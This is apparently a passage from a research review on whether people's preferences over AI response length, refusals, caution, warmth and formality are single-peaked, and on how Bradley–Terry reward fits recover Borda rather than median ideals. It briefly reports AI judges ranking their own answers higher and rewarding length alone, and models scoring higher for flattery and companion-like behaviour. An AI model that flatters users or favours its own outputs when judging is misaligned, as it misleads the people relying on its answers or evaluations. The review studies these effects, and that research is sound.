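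A rater with no opinion about caution will usually fail a five-level test, and a researcher could mistake this for a valley. Repeating the test helps distinguish the two, because a real valley reappears, while the ratings of someone without an opinion form a different pattern each time. But excluding every inconsistent rater would go too far, because someone who wavers between 150 and 180 words may firmly prefer both to 1,000. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who picks one answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference. Because exclusions can change the outcome considerably, researchers should report results with and without the inconsistent raters.

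Two raters may each give consistent answers about "formality" while one has grammar in mind and the other politeness, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect this. Raters might also choose the middle option because it looks like a safe compromise, which would produce a single peak whatever the levels were. Repeating the test with a different range, such as 150 to 3,000 words instead of 20 to 1,000, can reveal this habit. A rater who wants 150 words will choose the shortest answer, while one who is drawn to the middle will choose something much longer.

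## What is known about preferences over length, formality, caution and refusals

Researchers have collected tens of thousands of human ratings that bear on length, refusals and tone, but usually for other purposes, such as learning which model people prefer. Most of the results are averages over many people. These averages can indicate roughly where raters' ideals lie and how consistent raters are, but they can't show whether each rater has a single peak.

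Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, and their judgments of length and refusals can differ from people's. Their judgments are therefore weak evidence of human ideals and should be treated separately.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

The largest body of evidence on length comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people. It compares answers to the same prompt and adjusts for which model wrote each answer, where the answer appeared on the screen, and eleven features other than length.

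Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any of the other eleven features. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. This effect is modest, since the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart.

The analysis could not have found any rater's ideal length, because it models the effect of length as a straight line in the logarithm of the word count. Under that model, a rater can prefer longer answers, prefer shorter ones or be indifferent, but can't have a peak at a length in between.

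The direction of the line still contains some information about a peak. Suppose a rater's loss is the squared distance between an answer's length and the ideal p, with both in log words, and the lengths on offer are spread symmetrically around an average of m. The best-fitting line through the rater's utilities then has

slope = 2(p − m).

The slope is positive whenever the ideal length is above the average length of the answers offered. That average was low in PRISM, where the models were instructed to keep their answers under 50 words and the median answer had 57.

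Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people differ in the weight they give to length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation across people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 91% of participants have a positive weight. A second method with weaker assumptions gives a much less precise estimate of the spread, but even at the upper end of its range, about 89% of the weights would be positive if they follow a bell curve.

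If these participants have single-peaked preferences, most of them, including the median rater, want answers longer than about 57 words. This lower bound is weak, since the median ideal could be 80 words or 800. It also rests on attributing the whole effect to a taste for length, but participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so some may have been rewarding information.

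The weight a person gave to length varied about as much between their own conversations as it did between people. Together, the two kinds of variation imply that shorter answers had the advantage in about one conversation in six. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, as one would expect if a rater's ideal length depends on the prompt.

### Requests for shorter and longer answers

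PRISM participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these comments with a set of rules and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones. An independent coder checked a sample and found that the rules missed about four in five requests of either kind, and that about a quarter of the comments they flagged were not requests. The percentages are therefore rough, but they show that participants wanted changes in opposite directions. The comments are some evidence that ideal length varies greatly between individuals, which *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* only asserted.

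The comments also matched the ratings. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their others. The fitted line predicts a weight close to zero for someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations. A rater whose ideal is near the average length on offer would have a weight close to zero, but so would a rater who doesn't care about length.

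Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate well how much weight any one person puts on length. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated this weight from each half. The two estimates correlated at only about 0.02. In simulations where people differed as much as the main analysis suggests, the correlation was still only about 0.04. A person's ideal length would be even harder to estimate, because it depends on how the preference curve bends as well as on its slope.

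The PRISM data could still support a crude test for valleys. Participants usually rated four answers to the same prompt, so a researcher could take three answers of different lengths and check how often the middle one got the lowest rating. If length were unrelated to ratings, this would happen a third of the time. A much lower figure would suggest that valleys are uncommon, but the answers came from different models and differed in far more than length. The data also contain no majority votes on length, because participants wrote their own prompts and so judged different answers.

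### Newer ratings, and how far the lean to length can go

For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues re-invited PRISM participants in September 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. The participants sent each opening prompt to four models at once and chose the answer they liked best. Each additional 100 characters, or roughly 17 words, multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57.

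The preference for longer answers must weaken at some length and may reverse. The average opening answer had between 262 and 355 characters, depending on the model, which is about 45 to 60 words. If the odds of being preferred kept growing with length at the same rate, an answer of 300 words (about 1,800 characters) would beat one of 355 characters by nearly 700 to 1. Few of the answers in either study were long enough to show where the preference weakens.

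Kirk and colleagues also trained one model on the pooled PRISM ratings and another that adapted to each participant. Participants rated conversations with the adapted model only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with the pooled model. Either their tastes differ little or their past ratings were too few to reveal the differences. The near-zero correlation between half-samples in the PRISM data suggests that the shortage of ratings is at least part of the reason.

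What people generally want from AI seems fairly stable. Two years after participants wrote descriptions of good AI behavior, Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The descriptions were broad, so this doesn't show that anyone's ideal response length stayed the same.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three human raters judging each of 21,690 pairs of answers. The raters slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then shrank.

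Raters who want answers of medium length would produce this pattern, because a much longer answer is more likely to overshoot their ideal. Watts and colleagues suspected instead that very long answers in these languages contained gibberish. The results also group pairs by difference in length, so a pair of 20 and 130 words counts the same as a pair of 180 and 290. They can't show an individual rater's peak, or even the length at which the average rater's preference turned.

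### How consistent the raters were

When Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of the pairs with the two answers swapped, the verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. If we ignore ties, 90% agreement implies that about 5% of verdicts were wrong. Each verdict was the majority of three raters, so the error rate for one rater would be about 14%. At that rate, a rater who ranks three lengths in axis order would show a false valley about 12% of the time.

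Judging several long conversations at once seems to be harder. Participants in PRISM-X rated and ranked the same four conversations in one session, and the highest-rated conversation was also ranked first in only 69% of cases. Researchers testing for single peaks should therefore measure the error rate in the same task the test uses.

### Lengths that help people understand

Three studies suggest that the amount of help people like may differ from the amount that serves them best. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 AI-written explanations of critical-thinking problems, seven of which ended in a wrong conclusion. The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. These are the estimated chances that a participant judged an explanation correctly:

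| Explanation | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Right | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The peak for wrong explanations is large but uncertain. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 36% to 71% for medium explanations and from 17% to 49% for long ones. There were only seven wrong explanations, with two or three in each third on average, so one unusually easy problem could account for much of the difference.

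Even if the peak is real, it is a peak in performance, not necessarily in preference. A person might catch more errors in a 70-word explanation and still prefer a 150-word one. Friedman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred more AI help with taking notes but did better on tests with an intermediate amount.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) also links longer answers to worse results. In AI tutoring conversations, each additional 100 words in the tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding and about 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding at any given length. Response length wasn't varied experimentally, so the tutor may have written more when a student was already lost.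 A more basic limit on the study as evidence about ideals is that nobody asked the students which response they liked.

### Refusals and the middle of the ladder

On the scale from full answer to full refusal, raters are most likely to rank the partial answer below the responses on both sides of it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 480 people in the United States judged responses to 20 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. For each request, participants imagined either a benign or a malicious motive.

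The responses came in five styles:

1. **Full compliance** gives a complete and specific answer.
2. **Partial compliance** gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
3. **Redirection** declines the request and offers related, safer information.
4. **Explained refusal** declines and gives reasons.
5. **Direct refusal** declines in a sentence.

On average, participants liked full compliance best, followed by partial compliance, explained refusal, redirection and direct refusal. Explained refusal ranked only slightly above redirection. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did.

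Participants also liked redirection slightly less than partial compliance or explained refusal, the steps on either side of it in the order above. If we put redirection next to direct refusal instead, this dip disappears and the averages fall steadily from one end to the other. Either order is defensible, since a redirection offers more help than an explained refusal but is less open about the reasons for declining. Because the difference is so small, the dip reflects the uncertain order of the steps more than people's tastes.

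The experiment couldn't show an individual's preference curve, because each participant judged only eight responses, each to a different request. Four were full answers, and the other four were one in each of the remaining styles. Zheng and colleagues chose this design so that participants wouldn't come to expect a particular style.

Quite a large minority could have put partial compliance last without changing the order of the averages. Here is a made-up example on a seven-point scale:

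| Raters | Full | Partial | Explained refusal | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The averages fall steadily, although 30% of the raters have a valley at the partial answer. The valley doesn't affect the winner in this example, because everyone likes the full answer best. An option that more than half the raters like best wins every majority vote, whatever the other raters prefer. The full answer may well have such a majority on requests like those of Zheng and colleagues, but average ratings can't confirm it.

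The participants also had little reason to worry about what a partial answer left out, because they were judging classic jokes and similar material, and the partial answers didn't reveal that they were incomplete. People may judge an incomplete answer more harshly in a case like the earlier one about taking two medicines together. The experiment also didn't include an answer with a caveat, which would fall between a full and a partial answer.

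Another result casts doubt on whether people have a settled ideal for strictness. After each response, participants judged what the model should have done. The style of the response they had just seen strongly predicted what they judged ethically appropriate, while the motive they had been asked to imagine made almost no difference. If seeing a response shapes people's view of the right one, their ideal may shift as they see more responses. Some may have no firm opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect of many raters.

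The PRISM ratings also show that people dislike refusals on average, but that this varies from person to person. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "as an AI", and found that an increase of one standard deviation was associated with ratings that were 2.14 points lower on average. This association varied across people, with a standard deviation of 3.43 points. If it follows a bell curve, about a quarter of participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of this language. The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where some people may want an AI to keep its opinions to itself.

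These phrases include both refusals and disclaimers, and counting them is a poor way to measure strictness because a bare refusal may contain only one. The estimates therefore show that people disagree about this kind of language, but they don't show where on the ladder each person's ideal lies.

### Caution and hedging

The average effect of caution on ratings in PRISM was close to zero. Chen and colleagues measured caution by counting words and phrases such as "seek professional advice", "please note" and "risk". A one-standard-deviation increase in that count was associated with a change of 0.05 points in the rating, with a standard error of 0.16.

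A flat line could mean several things. Suppose raters score three levels of caution, and we average their scores:

| Raters | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All want medium | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All dislike medium | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Half want low, half want high | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody cares | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best-fitting straight line is flat in all four cases. In the first, medium caution easily beats the other levels. In the second, every rater likes a middle level least. In the third, every rater may have a single peak, but the group is evenly split and no level beats the others.

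The PRISM data count somewhat against the third case, because Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that people differ in the weight they give to these phrases. The data can't distinguish between the other three cases, because a straight-line fit looks the same whether everyone prefers the middle, dislikes it or doesn't care.

The phrase count may also be a bad measure of caution, since it had no association with how safe participants judged an answer to be. An answer about rock climbing may mention risk several times without being cautious, and a careful answer about medicine may need only one warning. When asked directly, participants rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100 on average. But those who rated safety as more important than other attributes did not detectably reward these phrases more than other participants did.

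Kirk and colleagues measured a related attribute, how far an answer commits to a clear position instead of hedging. A language model scored each conversation on this from 1 to 10. The score had no detectable effect on participants' ratings, although in a separate analysis each extra point raised the odds of ranking a conversation first by about 7%. This too was a straight-line estimate, so it could have missed a widespread preference for moderate hedging.

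### Warmth and formality

Kirk and colleagues also scored relationship-seeking, the degree to which a model presented itself as a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences or encouraging an emotional bond. With length and three other traits held constant, each extra point on the ten-point scale went with a rating 1.11 points higher out of 100. Each extra point for flattery and excessive agreement, which they scored separately, went with a rating 2.25 points higher.

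Relationship-seeking is only one form of warmth, since a doctor can be warm without pretending to be a friend. The analysis also fitted a single slope for all participants, so it couldn't show whether some people dislike relationship-seeking or like it only up to a point. It seems quite likely that many people's ideal level is in the middle of the scale, because a little friendliness is pleasant but a chatbot that claims to share their childhood memories is odd.

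The participants gave their ratings after short conversations, and people might want a different level of warmth from an assistant they use every day. Models trained on PRISM ratings scored 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking than other models. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of amplifying a trait people reward in the short term.

There is much less evidence on formality. Watts and colleagues read some of the judgments in their study and observed that human raters tended to prefer friendlier answers, meaning ones with good formatting, everyday language and examples. They didn't measure formality on its own, so the raters may have been responding to the examples or the formatting. Even a preference for everyday language over stiff language wouldn't show whether raters like slang better still.

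Some of these languages would suit a proper test. Hindi, for example, has three words for "you" that range from intimate to respectful, so a writer can change the level of formality and almost nothing else. If raters judged the same answer in all three versions, it would be easy to see whether they rated the middle one lowest. The test would cover only one part of formality, but there would be little doubt about the order of the levels.

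### AI judges

AI judges also tend to favor longer answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated conversations with patients, the difference was 1.66 to 3 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges were shown.

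Longer medical answers may be more complete, and the physicians' review that could settle this is unfinished. But Ansari and colleagues describe another experiment in which some AI judges still gave long answers high scores after researchers had paired the answers with unrelated questions, so some judges evidently give higher scores for length alone. The models also ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, which suggests that a judge's apparent ideal is partly its own style.

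It isn't clear that AI judges favor length more than people do. In the Indian-language study, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, and human raters favored longer answers slightly more. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant, and the simulated participants favored length about as much as the real ones.

The simulated participants were much worse at matching individuals. When GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations and ranked them, it picked that person's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The person's own ratings matched their ranking 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it also gave relationship-seeking less weight than people did. Testing AI judges for single peaks would be easy, because a language model can cheaply judge five lengths of the same answer thousands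 of times. But we couldn't infer from the results whether the people those judges imitate have single peaks.

Zheng and colleagues gave the five styles of response to five reward models and to GPT-4o as a judge. Among the alternatives to a full refusal-free answer, people liked partial compliance best, but the AI judges often scored it lowest. If a judge also scores the full answer above partial compliance, its scores have a valley in the middle of the ladder, so they aren't single-peaked as the median argument assumes. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore introduce a valley that the human averages don't have.

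The same researchers found that nine language models rarely complied partially on their own. People who compare ordinary model outputs will therefore see few examples of partial compliance, and the comparisons that developers collect may contain little information about how people rate it.

### The evidence by attribute

None of these studies directly tests whether individual raters have single-peaked preferences. For each attribute, the table gives the best evidence on human preferences and the data still needed for such a test.

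| Attribute | Best evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Chen and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues | Most raters favor the longer of two short answers, and a minority want shorter ones | One person's judgments of the same content at five or more lengths, up to about 1,000 words |
| Strictness of refusal | Zheng and colleagues | On average, people like full answers best, partial answers next and direct refusals least | One person's judgments of every step for the same request, including an answer with a caveat |
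| Caution | Chen and colleagues | The number of caution phrases has no clear effect on average ratings | A better measure of caution, and a separate curve for each rater |
| Warmth | Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking slightly raises ratings after short conversations | Graded levels of warmth with the content held fixed, and ratings after longer use |
| Formality | Watts and colleagues | Raters may prefer everyday language, judging by informal observation | Ratings of the same content at several levels of formality |

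## What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when preferences are single-peaked

Even if every rater's preferences are single-peaked and the median rater's ideal level wins every majority vote, the reward model may give its highest score to a different level. This is because a Bradley–Terry fit follows Borda scores instead of majority votes, and Borda scores depend partly on which outputs the developer shows to raters.

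### The Borda theorem

For a single prompt, let D(y) be the chance that an output drawn from the comparison pool is y. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, with a tie counting as half. The Borda score of y is its average support against the pool:

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) × P(y ≻ z)

Suppose the developer draws both outputs in each pair independently from the pool, sends each pair to a random rater and collects unlimited comparisons. Suppose also that every output can have any score. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the outputs in the pool exactly by their Borda scores. The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in a few lines, runs as follows, with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

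1. The expected loss is −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).
2. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).
3. The right-hand side has the form f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)). Each term of f rises with t, so f does too.
4. One output therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

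The fit reproduces each output's actual win rate against the pool (step 2), but its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if, for example, every rater prefers one output to all the others, because raising that output's score always lowers the loss. A small penalty on large scores solves this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with a penalty and equally common outputs, the win rate equals the predicted win rate plus a multiple of the score. That sum also rises with the score, so the ranking stays the same.

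Ernst Zermelo found the equality in step 2 in 1929, while working on how to rank players in a tournament. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. According to Halpern and colleagues, they all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model gave the true chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to models trained on human feedback. They count a rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning something that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model.

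### Five raters whose median ideal loses

Five raters with single-peaked preferences are enough to separate the Borda winner from the median:

| Raters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | short | medium | long |
| 2 | medium | long | short |

The median ideal is short, which beats medium and long by three votes to two each. But medium gets the most votes overall, with two against short and five against long, for a total of seven. Short gets six and long gets two. If the developer samples the three lengths equally often, medium has the highest Borda score, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts medium about 0.305 above short and short about 1.24 above long.

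| Pair | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 60% | 42% |
| Short over long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium over long | 100% | 82% |

The unanimous vote for medium over long causes the reversal. Fitting that vote requires a large gap between the scores for medium and long, while fitting the divided vote between short and long requires a small one. The scores can't have both gaps if short is above medium.

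Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use the same pattern of rankings, with colors instead of lengths. They point out that the third option changes the result even though it doesn't affect how anyone ranks the other two. If the raters had compared only short and medium answers, the fit would have put short about 0.41 ahead.

The reversal can occur without a unanimous vote. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one item narrowly beats two others, yet the fit scores it below one of them. The winning item's support is σ(ε) against each rival, and the second item's support against the third is σ(5ε). For small ε, the fitted scores of the three items are about 8ε/3, 10ε/3 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the support shares are about 52.5%, 52.5% and 62.2%. A group of 1,000 single-peaked raters could produce these shares if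 they ranked three lengths as follows: 525 short, medium, long; 97 medium, long, short; and 378 long, medium, short. The median ideal is short, but medium gets the highest score.

Raters who understand the Borda rule also have a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the group of five, suppose two of the three raters who want short answers falsely rank medium last. Medium's total falls from seven votes to five, and short wins. Under the median rule, they would have got the same result by reporting their ideal honestly. Their false rankings would also look like valleys in the rating data, so a researcher could mistake them for a real failure of single-peakedness.

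### How the comparison pool moves the peak

The conditions in this part follow from the Borda theorem, but they are derived here rather than taken from a published paper.

Let s, m and l be the shares of short, medium and long answers in the pool. For the five raters,

Borda(short) = 0.5s + 0.6m + 0.6l

Borda(medium) = 0.4s + 0.5m + l

The difference is 0.1s + 0.1m − 0.4l, which equals 0.1 − 0.5l because the shares add up to one. Short comes first only if long answers make up less than 20% of the pool, regardless of how the rest is split between short and medium answers.

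Long answers help medium here for a general reason. If a single-peaked rater prefers level x to level y, and x < x′ < y, then the rater also prefers x′ to y, because the middle level can't be the least favorite of the three. So x′ would win every vote against y that x wins. Comparison outputs above two levels can therefore only favor the higher of the two and, by the same reasoning, outputs below both can only favor the lower. As a result, the fitted peak tends to shift toward the levels of the outputs in the comparison pool.

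For the same reason, adding very short answers, which no rater likes best, can return short to first place. Suppose the three raters who like short best rank very short second, and the other two rank it last. If each of the four lengths makes up a quarter of the pool, short's Borda score is 0.675 and medium's is 0.575.

Suppose raters on a continuous axis make no errors and always prefer the level nearer to their ideal. The share who prefer x to a higher level y is then the share whose ideals are below the midpoint, (x + y)/2. Each rater prefers x to the part of the pool that is farther from their ideal than x is. The Borda score of x is the average size of that part across raters.

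Such raters never fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, at least with a reward that changes smoothly. A smooth reward predicts nearly equal support for responses of 300 and 301 words, but raters with shorter ideals all prefer 300 and those with longer ideals all prefer 301. The fitted reward therefore depends on how the model's errors average out over the pool. Under two conditions, they average out so that the median ideal gets the highest reward.

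**A wide, even pool.** Let the pool be uniform over a range of width W. The levels nearer to an ideal p than x is fill an interval of length 2|x − p|. If that interval lies inside the pool for every rater,

Borda(x) = 1 − (2/W) × (average distance from x to the ideals)

The median has the smallest average distance to the ideals, so it has the highest Borda score. All the intervals fit if the pool extends past the lowest and highest ideals by at least the distance between those two ideals. Levels outside the range of ideals can't have the highest score, because every rater prefers the nearer end of that range to any level beyond it.

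This condition is hard to meet for length. The seven raters from the section on Black's theorem had ideals of 80, 120, 150, 200, 300, 500 and 900 words. To meet it, the pool would have to run from −740 to 1,720 words. If raters judged nearness by ratio instead, the pool would have to run from about 7 to about 10,000 words, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a pool spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 words, the seven raters' Borda score still peaks at 200 words, the median of their preferred lengths. If the developer removes every answer shorter than 200 words, the peak moves to 300. The 300-word answer then beats a random answer from the pool about 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the 200-word answer, even though four of the seven raters prefer the 200-word answer to the 300-word one.

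A narrow pool distorts the result more. If almost every comparison answer has 90 words, a 100-word answer wins six of the seven raters' votes against a typical one, and a 200-word answer wins five, so the fit scores the 100-word answer higher. The fit correctly shows that raters want longer answers than the model usually writes, but it doesn't show how much longer.

The median ideal also ranks first if the pool and the ideals are both symmetric about the same point and the ideals become less common with distance from it. To see this, put that point at 0 and let F(t) be the share of ideals below t. Take two pool levels, d and −d.

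1. The center's average support against these two levels is F(d/2).
2. A level h between 0 and d has average support ½F((d + h)/2) + ½F((d − h)/2). The points (d + h)/2 and (d − h)/2 lie equally far on either side of d/2.
3. Since ideals thin out away from the center, F rises more and more slowly above 0. Its average at those two points is therefore no higher than F(d/2).
4. A level farther out than d has at most half of the raters on its side against either pool level. The center has at least half.
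5. The same holds for levels below the center, and the whole pool consists of such pairs, so no level has a higher Borda score than the center.

Symmetry alone does not guarantee that the fit peaks at the median. Suppose nine raters want 200 words, two want 500 and nine want 800. The median ideal, 500 words, beats any other length by at least 11 votes to nine. Suppose also that the pool consists almost entirely of answers of 150, 200, 250, 750, 800 and 850 words in equal numbers, with an occasional one of 500. The 500-word answer wins 55% of the vote against each of the six common lengths. The 800-word answer averages 57.5% against them, mainly because every rater prefers it to 850 words, and the 200-word answer does equally well by symmetry. The fit therefore has two equal peaks, at 200 and 800, instead of one at the median.

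When the symmetric condition holds, the typical comparison answer is already at the median. Developers usually sample the comparison answers from the model they are training, so the fit is most reliable where that model needs the least correction. In the PRISM data, most participants seemed to want longer answers than the typical one, so a Bradley–Terry fit to such a pool would probably put the peak at too short a length.

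A developer who can produce answers at fixed levels could avoid the pool's influence by asking raters to compare only neighboring levels. The fit can then set the gap between each compared pair separately, so it can match the vote on every pair exactly. With an odd number of single-peaked raters, a majority prefers the neighbor closer to the median ideal, so the fitted reward peaks there. For the five raters, short would be about 0.41 above medium, and medium would be as far above long as the penalty on large scores allows. However, the developer must know the axis in advance, and neighboring levels are the hardest for raters to tell apart.

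### Near-duplicate answers

A pool can also become unbalanced because it contains many versions of one answer. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to produce the same few answers in different words. The number of versions of each answer then reflects the developer's sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences.

Suppose the five raters compare two short answers, three medium ones and one long one. The long answer makes up about 17% of the pool, so short comes first. If the developer adds a paraphrase of the long answer, long answers make up about 29% and medium comes first, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed and none of them likes either long answer best.

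Voting theorists call such copies clones. Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an answer barely changes the fitted rewards and the two copies get nearly equal rewards. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. In a case study, they had language models judge answers to one prompt and compared the fitted rewards with and without added clones. They found that the clones changed the rewards from the standard fit significantly more than those from a weighted fit they had designed.

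The weighted fit weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. An answer with many near-copies splits its region with them, so the copies add almost nothing to the group's total weight.

If length were the only dimension of that space, this weighting would make the pool roughly uniform over lengths, which is the first condition for recovering the median. But the space usually comes from a model's numerical representation of whole texts, and answers spread evenly there may not be spread evenly over lengths. Robustness to clones also doesn't guarantee that the Condorcet winner comes first. For example, with one short, one medium and one long answer, each with a third of the weight, the five raters' reward still peaks at medium.

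*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to gain from entering copies, in public rankings of language models based on users' pairwise votes. Even if all users share the same tastes and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a company that enters several copies of one model has several chances of a lucky score. This advantage disappears with enough votes. The effect of copies in the five-rater example would remain, because it comes from disagreement among the raters rather than a shortage of data.

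### Majority-vote labels

A developer can keep the Bradley–Terry loss and change the labels. Several raters judge each pair, and the developer records the majority's choice as a single comparison. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF and prove that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of pairwise majority votes they win. The Borda theorem explains this result, because when every recorded share is 0% or 100%, an output's average support against equally common rivals is the fraction of them it beats.

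The majority votes of an odd number of single-peaked raters form a ranking, with the Condorcet winner first because it wins every vote. Among the five raters, short wins two votes, medium one and long none. Because the votes form a ranking, one set of scores can agree with every label, and only such scores let the loss approach zero. The reward therefore peaks at the median ideal, however often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears.

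The labels no longer show the size of the majority, so a 51% vote counts as much as a unanimous one. With no dissenting labels to limit them, the gaps between scores also grow until a penalty or the end of training stops them.

For the guarantee to hold, the vote has to include all the raters whose median the developer wants, or enough of them to get the majority right. Suppose instead that the developer sends each pair to a few random raters from a large population with the same three-to-two split. Even a sound majority in the population often loses in a small sample. The chance that the label favors short over medium, and the largest share of long answers at which short still comes first, are:

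| Raters per pair | Label favors short over medium | Short comes first if long answers are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 30% |
| 5 | 68% | 37% |
| 11 | 75% | 51% |

If h is the chance in the second column, the limit in the third column is 2h − 1. When the three lengths are equally common, long answers make up 33% of the pool. Majority labels from three raters would still rank medium first, but majority labels from five would rank short first. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have three to five raters per pair, so majority labels from data of this size would move the reward toward the median but might not reach it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already train on majority labels.

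### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that standard training often needs no repair. Extra labels cost money, so developers usually have one rater judge each pair. They prove that with exactly one label per pair of responses, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority ranking when the votes form a consistent ranking. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice despite the failures that voting theory predicts.

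The proof concerns the labels collected, not the population of raters. The paper defines one response's support against another as the proportion of their collected comparisons that it won. With one label per pair, that proportion is always 0% or 100%. The "majority" is then a single rater, so the standard loss is the same as the majority-label loss.

Suppose a developer collects one label for each of the three pairs, each time from a random member of the group of five:

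| Labels | Chance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Short beats medium and long | 36% | short |
| Medium beats short and long | 40% | medium |
| Short beats medium, medium beats long, long beats short | 24% | all three tie |

The theorem holds in every row, since the fit ranks the winner of the collected labels first whenever there is one. But the group's own Condorcet winner comes first only 36% of the time, less often than medium does, and adding levels makes it come first even less often. For the seven raters, if each comparison between the median ideal of 200 words and one of the other six ideals goes to one random rater, 200 words wins all six only about 8% of the time.

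The claim still fails when a reward model is trained on many prompts. Each pair of texts has only one label, but the model learns what similar answers have in common, so it combines thousands of conflicting labels for each pair of lengths. If raters split in the same way on each prompt, short beats medium in about 60% of the comparisons between them, and medium beats long in nearly all of theirs. A reward that depends only on length will then put medium about 0.305 above short, as before.

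Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice of asking a labeler to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks all of them, the response that wins in the collected labels is that person's favorite. Across prompts, the reward model still combines the rankings of different people.

The paper calls the good behavior of standard RLHF largely incidental, a result of limited budgets, and recommends using the majority label when several people judge each pair. That advice is sounder than the claim that one label is enough, because one label per pair does not guarantee that a developer will recover the median of a whole population.

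### Losses for other voting rules

Another option is to keep every rater's label and replace the logistic loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design smooth losses for the Copeland and Kemeny rules. The Kemeny rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. For the five raters, short > medium > long contradicts four choices and medium > short > long contradicts five, so the Kemeny rule ranks short first.

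The Kemeny-style loss for one comparison is

loss = σ(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))/τ)

where τ is a small positive number. The loss is near 0 if the scores agree with the rater and near 1 if they don't. Unlike the logistic loss, it barely changes once a gap is large, so a unanimous vote can't keep pulling medium further above long at short's expense. An and colleagues prove that, as τ shrinks, the best scores approach a Kemeny ranking, provided the reward model can represent one.

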